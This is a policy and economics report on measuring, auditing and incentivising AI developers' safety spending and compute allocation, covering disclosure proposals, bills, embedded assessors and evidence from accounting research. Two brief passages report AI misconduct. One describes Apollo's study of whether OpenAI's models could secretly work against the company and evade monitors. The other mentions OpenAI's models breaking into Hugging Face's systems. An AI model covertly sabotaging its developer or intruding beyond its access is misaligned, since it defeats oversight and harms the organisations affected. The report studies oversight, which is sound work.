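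This silence is weak evidence about how much these companies do on safety. A developer with a large safety programme may see no benefit in publishing a figure that others could call too low. Even Anthropic, which is known for safety, reported a share of 6%, which sounds small. But outsiders also have no figures to rebut a charge that a silent company neglects safety.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

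The published measures differ in almost every respect that matters for a comparison.

| Measure | Unit | Compared with | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Compute | All AI research compute | One week in July 2026 | Safety work, leaving out equal cases |
| Anthropic, 12% | Compute | Compute for AI-driven research | The same week | The same |
| OpenAI's pledge, 20% | Compute | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | One research programme |
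| OpenAI's monitoring, 20% | Compute | The work that the system covers | From August 2026 | Running the monitor |
| OpenAI's workweeks, up 77% | Staff time | The January level | January to September 2026 | Safety and alignment research |
| Publication shares | Posts or papers | Each company's own list | Up to ten years | Titles that a model judged to be about safety |

A single company could produce very different numbers by these methods. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute a week, of which 500 go to research, including 30 for safety research. It uses another 40 units to monitor the riskiest 200 units of its research. It employs 800 researchers, 120 of them on safety, and 16 of its last 40 research posts were about safety. It could truthfully report any of these figures:

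- safety research takes 6% of research compute;
- safety research and monitoring together take 7% of all compute;
- 15% of researchers work on safety;
- monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the work it covers;
- 40% of research posts are about safety.

Suppose a rival of the same size uses 60 of its 500 units of research compute for safety, uses 5 units to monitor only 50 units of work, and employs 80 safety researchers out of 800. Its safety share is 12% of research compute, against the first company's 6%, and 10% of staff, against 15%. Its monitoring overhead is 10%, against 20%. If each company published only its best figure, the first would advertise 40% of posts and the second 12% of research compute, although their weekly totals for safety research and monitoring are close, at 70 and 65 units.

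The developers haven't published enough information to convert the real figures to a common basis. A reader comparing OpenAI's monitoring overhead with Anthropic's 6% would need to know how much of OpenAI's work the monitor covers, how much compute OpenAI uses for research, and whether Anthropic counts its own monitoring as safety research. Comparing OpenAI's workweeks with any share would require OpenAI's January total for every research area. Even then, the two companies might classify the same project differently.

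## Proposed safety and compute reports and how they would be checked

Developers' safety figures would be easier to compare if every developer calculated them in the same way and an outsider checked the results. Larsen and Dean propose this for compute. Each developer would regularly publish a compute allocation report, showing how it divided its compute among uses such as serving customers, capability work and safety. They see the reports as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. They published the plan quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

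### From a log of jobs to a published report

The company first builds a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For a research experiment, the company also records the code and data, the AI agent that started the experiment (if one did), and any further jobs the experiment started. When a model answers a customer, the company records which model it was, how much text it processed, and whether the exchange will later help train a model. It also keeps a transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data. The entry for a monitor points to the job the monitor is watching.

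These links are useful because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. An auditor with questions about one experiment could trace it to the agent that launched it, and then to everything else that agent ran.

The company then converts its chip-hours to one unit, since an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. Larsen and Dean suggest using the equivalent of an hour on an H100, a common Nvidia chip. Suppose a developer's safety researchers use 20,000 hours on H100s, and its other staff use 80,000 hours on a newer chip. Safety accounts for 20% of the raw hours. If each new chip counts as two H100s, safety's share is 20,000 ÷ 180,000, or 11.1%, and if it counts as three, the share is 7.7%. Both ratios could be defensible, because a chip may be three times as fast as an H100 at one kind of work and only twice as fast at another. Larsen and Dean therefore want each report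 to include its conversion ratios. Companies have no standard method for these counts, though *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for writing one.

Next, the company uses an AI classifier and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Shared work counts as capability work, as it does under Westover and Sheffield's definition. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle because chips were broken, switched off, held as spares or newly delivered.

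Including idle time in the log lets an auditor compare it with the number of chips the company has. For example, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log shows 31.2 million chip-hours of work, the company should be able to account for the other 2.4 million as idle time.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would give the allocation, explain how the company estimated and audited it, list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. A project that used a tenth of all non-capability compute would have a 96% chance of appearing in 30 draws, and one that used a hundredth would have a 26% chance. Each report would therefore cover most of the large projects and a changing selection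 of the small ones.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report.

### Why the figures should carry legal liability

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the reports where false statements carry penalties. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on compute, so publishing in the state's safety frameworks would be only a first step. Companies would face more liability if they published the reports in financial disclosures, or if a regulation required the reports and set penalties large enough to deter violations.

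The chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the US must personally certify its quarterly and annual reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Investors can also sue over misleading statements. Larsen and Dean expect this kind of legal risk to change how the company works internally, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure of the figures before signing. They accept that some risk of misclassification and deception would remain.

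The reports would fit imperfectly into financial disclosures. Companies file their main reports every quarter, so the two-week figures would have to be combined or published through another channel between filings. Securities law also mainly covers errors that matter to investors. If a company reported a safety share of 6% when the true figure was 4%, its profits would be the same, and a court might decide that investors had no reason to care. A regulation written for these reports could penalise the error whether or not it affected investors, and could also cover companies whose shares are not publicly traded.

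### Four safety shares from one report

Larsen and Dean illustrate their plan with an invented report:

| Use of compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output reused in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capability research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the non-capability research counts as safety, readers could calculate at least four different safety shares:

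| What counts as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% |
| Non-capability research | The two research categories | 4 ÷ 68 = 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |
| Non-capability research and classifiers | Compute in use | 8 ÷ 93 = 8.6% |

The second is the closest in kind to Anthropic's published 6%, although Anthropic has a looser rule for shared work.

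Each share can change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a power failure raised idle time from 7% to 17% and cut every other use in proportion, safety's share of all compute, with classifiers included, would fall from 8% to 7.1%, while its share of compute in use would stay at 8.6%. If the company gained customers and bought more chips to serve them, safety's share of all compute would fall but its share of research compute would not. The report gives all six lines, so readers can see which of these happened.

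### Limits, targets and tax credits

The reports alone wouldn't require a company to change anything. Larsen and Dean would combine them with a limit on the share of compute that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add about a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI that does AI research.

A second invented report shows what such a shift might look like. Capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Non-capability research and classifiers each rise from 4% to 11%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, taking about 70% of the compute that moves. A cap on capability work doesn't require any of the freed compute to go to safety, and a company that needs revenue would have good reason to sell most of it.

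IFP, a US think tank, proposes making the shift conditional on risk thresholds. Policymakers would decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources either to spreading the benefits of existing AI or to making further automation of research safer. Readers couldn't tell from a safety total alone whether a company had responded, because spending more on applications would also count as a response.

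AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a blunter option, a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference (running models they have already trained). This rule would be easy to check, but without exceptions it would also stop safety research that involves training models.

A target for safety spending instead sets a minimum amount of safety work. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This request was voluntary, but a law could make it mandatory.

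Larsen and Dean's first invented company is far below a third. If its research compute stands in for its research budget, safety receives 4 units out of 68. It could reach a third in several ways:

| How the company reaches one-third | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 64 |
| Move work from capability to safety | 22.7 | 45.3 |
| Add safety work only | 32 | 64 |
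| Cut capability work only | 4 | 8 |

The company could meet the target by doing eight times as much safety research while its capability research continued at full speed, or by doing no more safety research than before while its capability research nearly stopped. In the second invented report, safety makes up 11 of 30 research units, or 37%, which meets the target. But if that company had cut capability research to the same 19 units and left safety at 4, its safety share would still have risen from 5.9% to 17.4%.

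The 2023 target also covered budgets, which include salaries, and "ethical use", which can include work on privacy or discrimination. A company could therefore spend a third of its research budget on salaries and ethical-use work while giving safety a much smaller share of its compute.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed in 2025 to reward safety research with a tax credit. A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill directly, so the company gains money by reporting a larger safety figure. How much it gains depends on the formula, and the simplified version of the existing US research credit shows how such a formula can work. A company receives 14% of the amount by which its qualifying research exceeds half its average for the previous three years:

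credit = 14% × (this year's spending − ½ × average of the previous three years)

Suppose a separate credit for safety research used the same formula. A developer has reported spending 100 on safety research every year, so it earns a credit of 14% × (100 − 50) = 7. It then relabels 50 of its existing spending as safety research and reports 150 from then on, without changing its work.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 and after |
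|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit without relabelling | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Credit with relabelling | 14 | 12.8 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Gain from relabelling | 7 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The relabelling doubles the credit in the first year. The gain then shrinks to half as the higher figures raise the three-year average, and it stays there as long as the company reports 150. A flat credit of 14% on all safety research would pay 7 for the relabelled work every year. A company that added 50 of new safety research would receive the same credit, so the tax authority would have to examine the projects to distinguish new research from relabelled work.

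A company facing a cap wants its capability figure to be small, and one claiming a credit wants its safety figure to be large, so both would prefer to classify shared work as safety. Larsen and Dean's strict rule for shared work would limit this problem by giving no credit for work that also improved capabilities, but it would also remove the reward for some of the most useful safety work.

### What the pending bills ask about safety resources

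*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills before the US Congress that would regulate the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison mentions no requirement in any of the bills to report how much money, compute or staff time goes to safety.

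| Bill | Position in early December 2026 | Who would test the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Newly introduced | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
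| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act focused on procedures. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that these duties would vary with the developer's size. As under California's law, a company could describe its plan in detail without saying how many people would carry it out.

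The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring a compute report. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. Compute is one of the main inputs, so CAISI could hardly enforce such a limit without records of how companies used it. Lifland argues that regulators would need these records even for many rules that don't mention compute, because a company could do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the records for a limit on inputs would measure capability work, not safety work.

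A fourth bill, the AI Systems Transparency Act, covers disclosure more generally. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that four senators from both parties were introducing it. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, the bill would require AI companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse. Companies would have to update these disclosures when they released a new model, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules. The disclosures would show which safeguards exist but, again, would leave out their cost.

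Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill. The policy framework behind it uses a spending figure only to decide which companies the rules cover. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. A company near the second threshold would therefore need a defensible total for its AI research spending, which is also the denominator for calculating the share spent on safety.

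Some proposals outside Congress address resources more directly. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that developers state which internal teams and outside bodies will evaluate a new model, what resources and support they have, and how many weeks or months they will get. This would reveal more about evaluation capacity than a company-wide safety total. If a developer reported that its testers had six weeks for one model and two for the next, a regulator could ask about the change before the second model's release. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different disclosure framework. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as a way for the government to see more of AI's role in developing new models.

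### What embedded assessors can see

Some outsiders already work inside a developer. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says the assessors can receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI's list of these resources includes saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff, but not spending records or logs of chip use.

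Apollo's terms are the most specific. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. The team will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will then publish two reports.

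OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from these reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

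Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) emphasises the restrictions on the assessments. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but these restrictions come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. Mowshowitz considers the four organisations good choices and welcomes the arrangement, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

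Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine. If a company restricts their access and they can't get enough evidence about something important, they must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Apollo's right to explain what it couldn't assess serves a similar purpose. But the terms differ between the four assessors, so readers can't assume that their findings rest on the same access.

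Auditors would also have limited time. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated on site for six days in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they described the agents' judgement as much worse than that of human researchers. An auditor of a compute log might have millions of entries to examine and would also have to decide whether to rely on AI agents.

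More developers may soon have to accept outside checks. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that a law should require independent monitors inside AI companies. The audits proposed are mostly technical. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, discuss outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices, which is a different task from checking a spending total.

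### Whether an auditor could attest to spending, classification or value

An auditor could attest to total spending with existing accounting methods. She can compare salaries with payroll records, and rented compute with invoices and bank payments. For a compute report, according to Lifland, she must verify both that the compute she can see was used as the company claims and that the company isn't using other compute she can't see.

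The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) judges that the amount and allocation of compute can be verified now or in the near future. It describes methods including audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, and mechanisms built into the hardware. Outside estimates could provide a rough check on the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the compute that five large developers use for research and for running models, including compute they rent. If a company's log showed only half the estimated compute, the auditor would have good reason to ask about the rest, although the estimate could be wrong.

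Classification is harder to check because the auditor needs to understand the research. She could sort a random sample of projects herself, report how often she agreed with the company, and then attest that the company followed its published rule, though not that the rule was the right one. She also couldn't confirm that a shared training run was 40% safety work, because that share can't be determined from any record of the run.

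The same error matters more for a small line in the report than for a large one. Larsen and Dean think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under great pressure to mislead. If that means 6% of all compute, a reported 64% for capability research could be between 58% and 70%, which would still show that it was the company's main use of compute. A reported 4% for non-capability research could be between 0% and 10%. A report accurate enough to enforce a cap on capability work might therefore be too imprecise to show whether safety work had doubled.

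Value would be the hardest item in the report to audit. Auditors check estimates of fair value by testing the data, the method and whether the assumptions are reasonable. They could do this if a company valued its test suite by the fees it saves on outside testers. But if most of the suite's value lies in preventing an unprecedented accident, they would have nothing to check the estimate against. They could confirm that a value of $50 million followed from the company's assumptions, but they could also confirm that a value of $5 million followed from different ones.

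## How reporting changes what firms invest in

Managers know what a report will contain when they decide what to spend, so a reporting rule can change their spending. Accounting researchers call such changes real effects. These effects could push a company's safety investment in either of two directions.

### Cutting unseen and spending for show

A developer has revenue of 1,000 and spends 20 on safety and 880 on everything else. Its income is 100, but analysts expect 105. If it reports only its total expenses, its managers can cut safety spending to 15 and meet the forecast. Investors see that expenses fell from 900 to 895, but can't tell whether the company became more efficient or less careful.

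A separate line for safety would expose that cut. But the managers could still cut safety to 15, move 5 of ordinary engineering costs onto the safety line, and report 20 for safety and 875 for everything else. Income would again be 105. Investors would wrongly conclude that safety investment had held steady and engineering had become cheaper.

Managers who care about the safety figure they report could also spend money on whatever raises it most cheaply. For example, rerunning old tests on thousands of chips raises a company's safety share of compute as much as a new containment study that uses the same amount of compute.

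### What happens when investors see intangible spending

Kanodia, Sapra and Venugopalan (2004), in *Should Intangibles Be Measured*, asked whether a company should measure its intangible investment and report it separately from operating expenses. They found that this choice changes what investors learn from the accounts, which changes how share prices respond and therefore how the company invests.

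Jiang (2025), in *Real effects of accounting disclosures*, works through a version of the model with a manager and a stock market. The manager first invests K in tangible assets, such as chips, and N in intangible ones, such as safety tools. Together they give the company a productive capacity of

q = K^α × N^β

where α and β are positive and add up to less than 1. Each investment makes the other more useful. The company earns an average profit of μq in each of two years, before the cost of the investments. A good first year tends to precede a good second one, so investors use the first year's results to predict the second's. After the first year, the share price equals the company's cash plus the profit that investors expect in the second year. The manager chooses K and N to make that price as high as possible on average.

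Everyone knows μ, α and β, but only the manager knows how much she meant to invest in intangibles. Actual spending on them also varies by chance. What investors see depends on the accounting rule:

- Under expensing, they see the exact amount of tangible investment, and income after all intangible spending.
- Under measurement, they see separate figures for tangible and intangible investment, but neither is exact. The accountant mistakes some intangible costs for tangible ones and confuses others with operating expenses.

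In equilibrium, investors correctly expect what the manager will invest, and she does what is best for her given their expectations. She may still invest too little. Under expensing, spending another dollar on safety tools would lower first-year income by $1 and raise it only by what the tools earned that year. Investors would not know about the extra tools, so they would not add the second year's benefit to the price. She therefore stops investing when the last dollar earns back just $1 in the first year, even though it would earn another $1 in the second.

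Investors can see a company's chips but not its safety tools. A company with more chips has more use for tools, so investors who see more chips assume that the company also has more tools. This leads the manager to invest too much in chips relative to tools.

Under measurement, the accountant adds intangible spending back to income, so that spending no longer makes the business look weak. But investors no longer see an exact figure for chips. They rely on what they expected the manager to invest and treat any difference from that amount in the reported figures as error. The manager now divides her money between chips and tools in the right proportion, but she may invest much less in both.

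The size of this effect depends on how much investors trust reported income. If b₁ is the weight they give to cash flow when they predict second-year profit, and b₂ the weight they give to income, the manager acts as if each dollar of yearly profit counted m times:

m = 1 + b₂ ÷ (1 + b₁)

With full information, m would be 2, one for each year. Measurement produces a larger capacity than expensing only if

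m > (1 + 1 ÷ (1 − β))^(α ÷ (α + β))

The left side depends on the quality of the accounts, and the right side on the technology. According to Jiang, measurement does better when classification errors are small, intangible spending is hard to predict, profits persist from year to year, and intangibles matter more relative to tangible assets. Measurement does harm when accountants cannot separate intangible spending from other costs with reasonable accuracy.

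### A small numerical case

Let α and β both be ¼ and μ be 40, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Assume that any surprise in first-year profit repeats in full in the second year, and that the random part of safety spending has the same variance as profit. Let w be the variance of the error in separating safety spending from operating expenses, divided by the variance of profit. Then m = 1 + 1 ÷ (1 + 3w), and the company invests 100m² in each asset under measurement.

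| What investors see | Chips | Safety tools | Profit over two years, before investment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both investments exactly | 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Chips exactly, safety within expenses | 356 | 153 | 1,222 | 713 |
| Separate figures, small error (w = 1/12) | 324 | 324 | 1,440 | 792 |
| Separate figures, large error (w = 3) | 121 | 121 | 880 | 638 |

Safety investment rises from 153 under expensing to 324 when it is measured accurately. If the measurements contain large errors, investment falls to 121, below its level under expensing, and the owners are worse off too.

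The break-even value of w depends on the reader's goal. Measurement gives a larger capacity than expensing if w is below about 0.3. It gives a larger net gain if w is below about 0.65, because the company divides its money better, and more safety investment if w is below about 1.1. A regulator who cared only about the amount of safety investment would therefore accept a less accurate report than the owners would.

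An AI developer could easily make large errors in classifying its work as safety or capability, because much of its safety work may also serve capability. Developers can measure how many chips they have far more accurately than they can classify what the chips were used for. A reporting system that made the chip figure less accurate in order to estimate their use could therefore cause the damage described in the model.

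The model applies only to safety investment that raises the company's own profits, such as safeguards that customers demand. Investors in the model would place no value on a containment system that protected only outsiders, however accurately the company measured it. Reporting such a system on a separate line could encourage investment in it only if investors, recruits or regulators cared about it for other reasons.

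The manager in this model also knows no more than investors about how profitable the investments are. Jiang describes a 2023 article in *The Accounting Review* that drops this assumption. Managers then have a reason to invest too much, because outsiders take high investment as a sign that managers expect high profits. A developer could similarly use a large safety budget to suggest that it expects to release powerful models soon.

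Separate figures seem useful to investors in ordinary companies. *Should Intangible Investments Be Reported Separately or Commingled with Operating Expenses?* estimated companies' spending on organisational knowledge and capabilities, which is usually reported within general expenses. Separating this spending made future earnings and share returns easier to predict. But researchers produced the estimates, so managers had no reason to change their spending to influence the figures.

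### Evidence from earnings targets

Executives admit that they would sacrifice useful spending to meet an earnings target. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% would give up economic value for smooth earnings, and 80% would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. 55% would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast.

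These answers are about what executives would do, and an executive may find it easier to admit to delaying an advertising campaign than to cutting a safety programme. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, instead compared injuries at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with injuries at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. They used records that individual US workplaces had sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

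*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017), the researchers' own account of their study, reports that injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat the earnings forecast, after controlling for other factors. The sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 establishment-years (an establishment-year is one workplace observed for one year) and excluded financial companies and regulated industries. In OHS Insider's simple comparison of data for 2002 to 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. That is roughly 42 injuries per 1,000 workers instead of 37.

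The injury rate peaked in the narrow band where managers had most to gain from a little extra income. If injuries simply rose when business was bad, or when it was good, one of the two comparison groups should have had the highest rate. The higher rates were also associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary expenses. But the study did not assign earnings pressure at random. A rush of orders could have both tired a company's workers and raised its income enough to narrowly beat its forecast.

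Attention from analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts. Those companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts. When analysts ask about safety, managers have a reason not to cut it to meet a forecast.

An AI developer may be under more pressure to increase revenue than quarterly profit. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. A manager at such a company could move chips from safety research to paying customers, and investors would see only faster growth. The harm would also be harder to detect than the injuries in Caskey and Ozel's data. A tired warehouse worker may get hurt the same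 week, but cancelling a study of deceptive models might have no visible effect for years, or ever.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act that requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include serious safety citations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must also file a notice within four business days.

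The law required companies to add up the safety records of all their mines and report them to investors. Almost none of this information was new, because the government's mine-safety agency already published inspections, violations and injuries for each mine on its website, typically within a day of an inspection.

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) used this to separate the effect of putting facts in a financial report from the effect of revealing them. (This is Hans Christensen, not the John Christensen who wrote with Demski.) They compared mines belonging to the 151 companies that the rule covered with mines whose owners had not registered with the SEC, measuring how much more the covered mines changed than the others. For example, if injuries at the unregistered owners' mines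 had fallen from 100 to 90 for unrelated reasons, a 13% effect would mean that injuries at the covered mines fell from 100 to about 78.

Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. The fall in injuries matters more, because a company could reduce citations by learning what inspectors look for.

Safety improvements also reduced workers' hourly output in coal mines, where the researchers had reliable data on output and working hours. The paper's abstract reports a fall in labour productivity of about 0.9%, while its text describes this figure as extra labour costs relative to revenue.

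Owners registered with the SEC might have reacted more strongly to the disaster even without the reporting rule. The researchers therefore checked that the two groups had followed similar trends since 2000. They also found no difference in how the groups responded to a 2006 safety law, which followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. These checks make the study the strongest of the three on cause and effect, though something else specific to 2010 could still explain the result.

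Investors seem to have contributed to the improvement. When a company filed a notice of imminent danger, its shares fell 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings in quarters with such notices. Funds that advertised socially responsible investment reduced theirs most. Investors responded more strongly to a citation in a company filing than to one that appeared only on the agency's website.

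### How far the mine results carry over

Government inspectors, who visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, write the citations that a mine owner reports. Christensen and colleagues found no rise in the less serious citations that companies could leave out of their reports, so inspectors do not appear to have downgraded violations to help the companies. An AI developer classifies its own compute, so it can raise its safety share by reclassifying work without making anyone safer. A mine owner might fail to report some injuries, but it cannot reduce them by relabeling accidents.

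The closest equivalent for AI would be a count of serious incidents, or of dangerous flaws that outside testers found and the developer had not repaired. Serious incidents are too rare to be as good a measure as mining injuries. If a developer had two in one year and one in the next, the drop could easily be luck. Outside testers could find flaws in larger numbers, but a developer's count might rise because the testers had improved.

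Lost output could also affect an AI developer differently from a mine. A mine that produces slightly less per hour still sells its coal, but a developer that slows down may fear that a rival will release a better model first, so it has a stronger reason to avoid slowing down. People who want to slow capability work would count some of the lost output as a benefit.

The finding about where information appears probably applies best to AI safety. Anthropic published its 6% on its own website, where researchers and journalists noticed it. If changing only where information appeared affected how mine owners behaved, putting the same figure in a quarterly report could influence managers more, even if readers learned nothing new.

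### When relabelling pays

Suppose that each extra percentage point of reported safety share is worth $6 million to a developer, because it makes recruiting easier and reassures large customers. Moving one point of compute to safety costs the developer $10 million in other work and brings $5 million in direct benefits, such as fewer failures. Without a report, the move would lose $5 million, so the developer would not make it. With a report, the move would gain $1 million, so reporting would raise real safety investment.

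The developer could instead relabel a point of existing work. The paperwork would cost $1 million, and the developer would pay a $10 million penalty if an auditor caught the relabeling.

| Chance of being caught | Gain from relabelling | Gain from real safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 million | $1 million |
| 20% | $3 million | $1 million |
| 40% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 60% | −$1 million | $1 million |

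For the same reward, a firm would report false figures if the auditor's chance of catching relabelling were below 40%, and do real work if it were above. If the penalty were only $1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's law, the firm would gain $4 million by relabelling even if the auditor always caught it. Spending floors and tax credits would strengthen both temptations by making each reported point worth more.

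An auditor would have a good chance of catching a company that reported its advertising as safety work, but a much lower chance of catching one that did the same with a training run that serves both safety and capability.

A company can spend for show and still pass an audit, because it reports the spending truthfully. If readers judge a developer by the share of its compute that goes to safety, the developer has a reason to prefer safety projects that use many chips, even if spending $10 million on experienced researchers would do more good. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) relates this kind of problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target, but still favours disclosing the metrics behind AI systems, because outsiders who cannot see them would probably misunderstand how the systems work. *Current Model Cards Are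 Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends aiming disclosure rules at real safety outcomes instead of lists of indicators. For safety investment, that would mean publishing what a project cost, what it found and what the developer changed as a result.

Leaving disclosure to each company creates a further bias. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reviews evidence that when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of better products tended to disclose and makers of worse ones often did not, while mandatory labels shifted demand and made consumers better off. It also cites studies in which prominent hygiene grades, which came from inspectors as mine citations do, improved restaurants' practices.

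### What models of AI competition add

Recent economic models of AI companies suggest that information alone may not produce enough safety investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider chooses its safety investment first, and the businesses know what it chose when they bargain over the price of access. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. But the provider may still invest too little, because the price doesn't repay it for all the benefits its customers receive. A perfect report would not help, since everyone in the model already has the information. The model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophes.

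Reports might instead help rivals trust one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing a technology that could destroy them both. Each can stop for good at any time, and once the danger is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does too. They both stop by a predictable point if each can see immediately when the other stops, but they may race until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly.

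Faster detection does not always help in this model. Suppose each company thinks its rival might be a reckless type that never stops. With moderate trust, faster detection can make it more attractive to wait for the rival to stop first, so an agreement to stop early fails. Even faster detection can restore the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh study stopping, not safety spending, but their result is relevant to Larsen and Dean's proposal to report compute every two weeks. A rival would learn of a slowdown much sooner than from a quarterly report, and might respond by slowing down too or by waiting to be sure.

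A company could also learn from a report that it is behind its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind a rival made less safe choices. This came from an exploratory analysis of a short, simplified race, and the experiment did not test transparency. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites theoretical work in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. If real developers behave this way, publishing how much compute each one uses for capability work could lead the slowest to cut safety.

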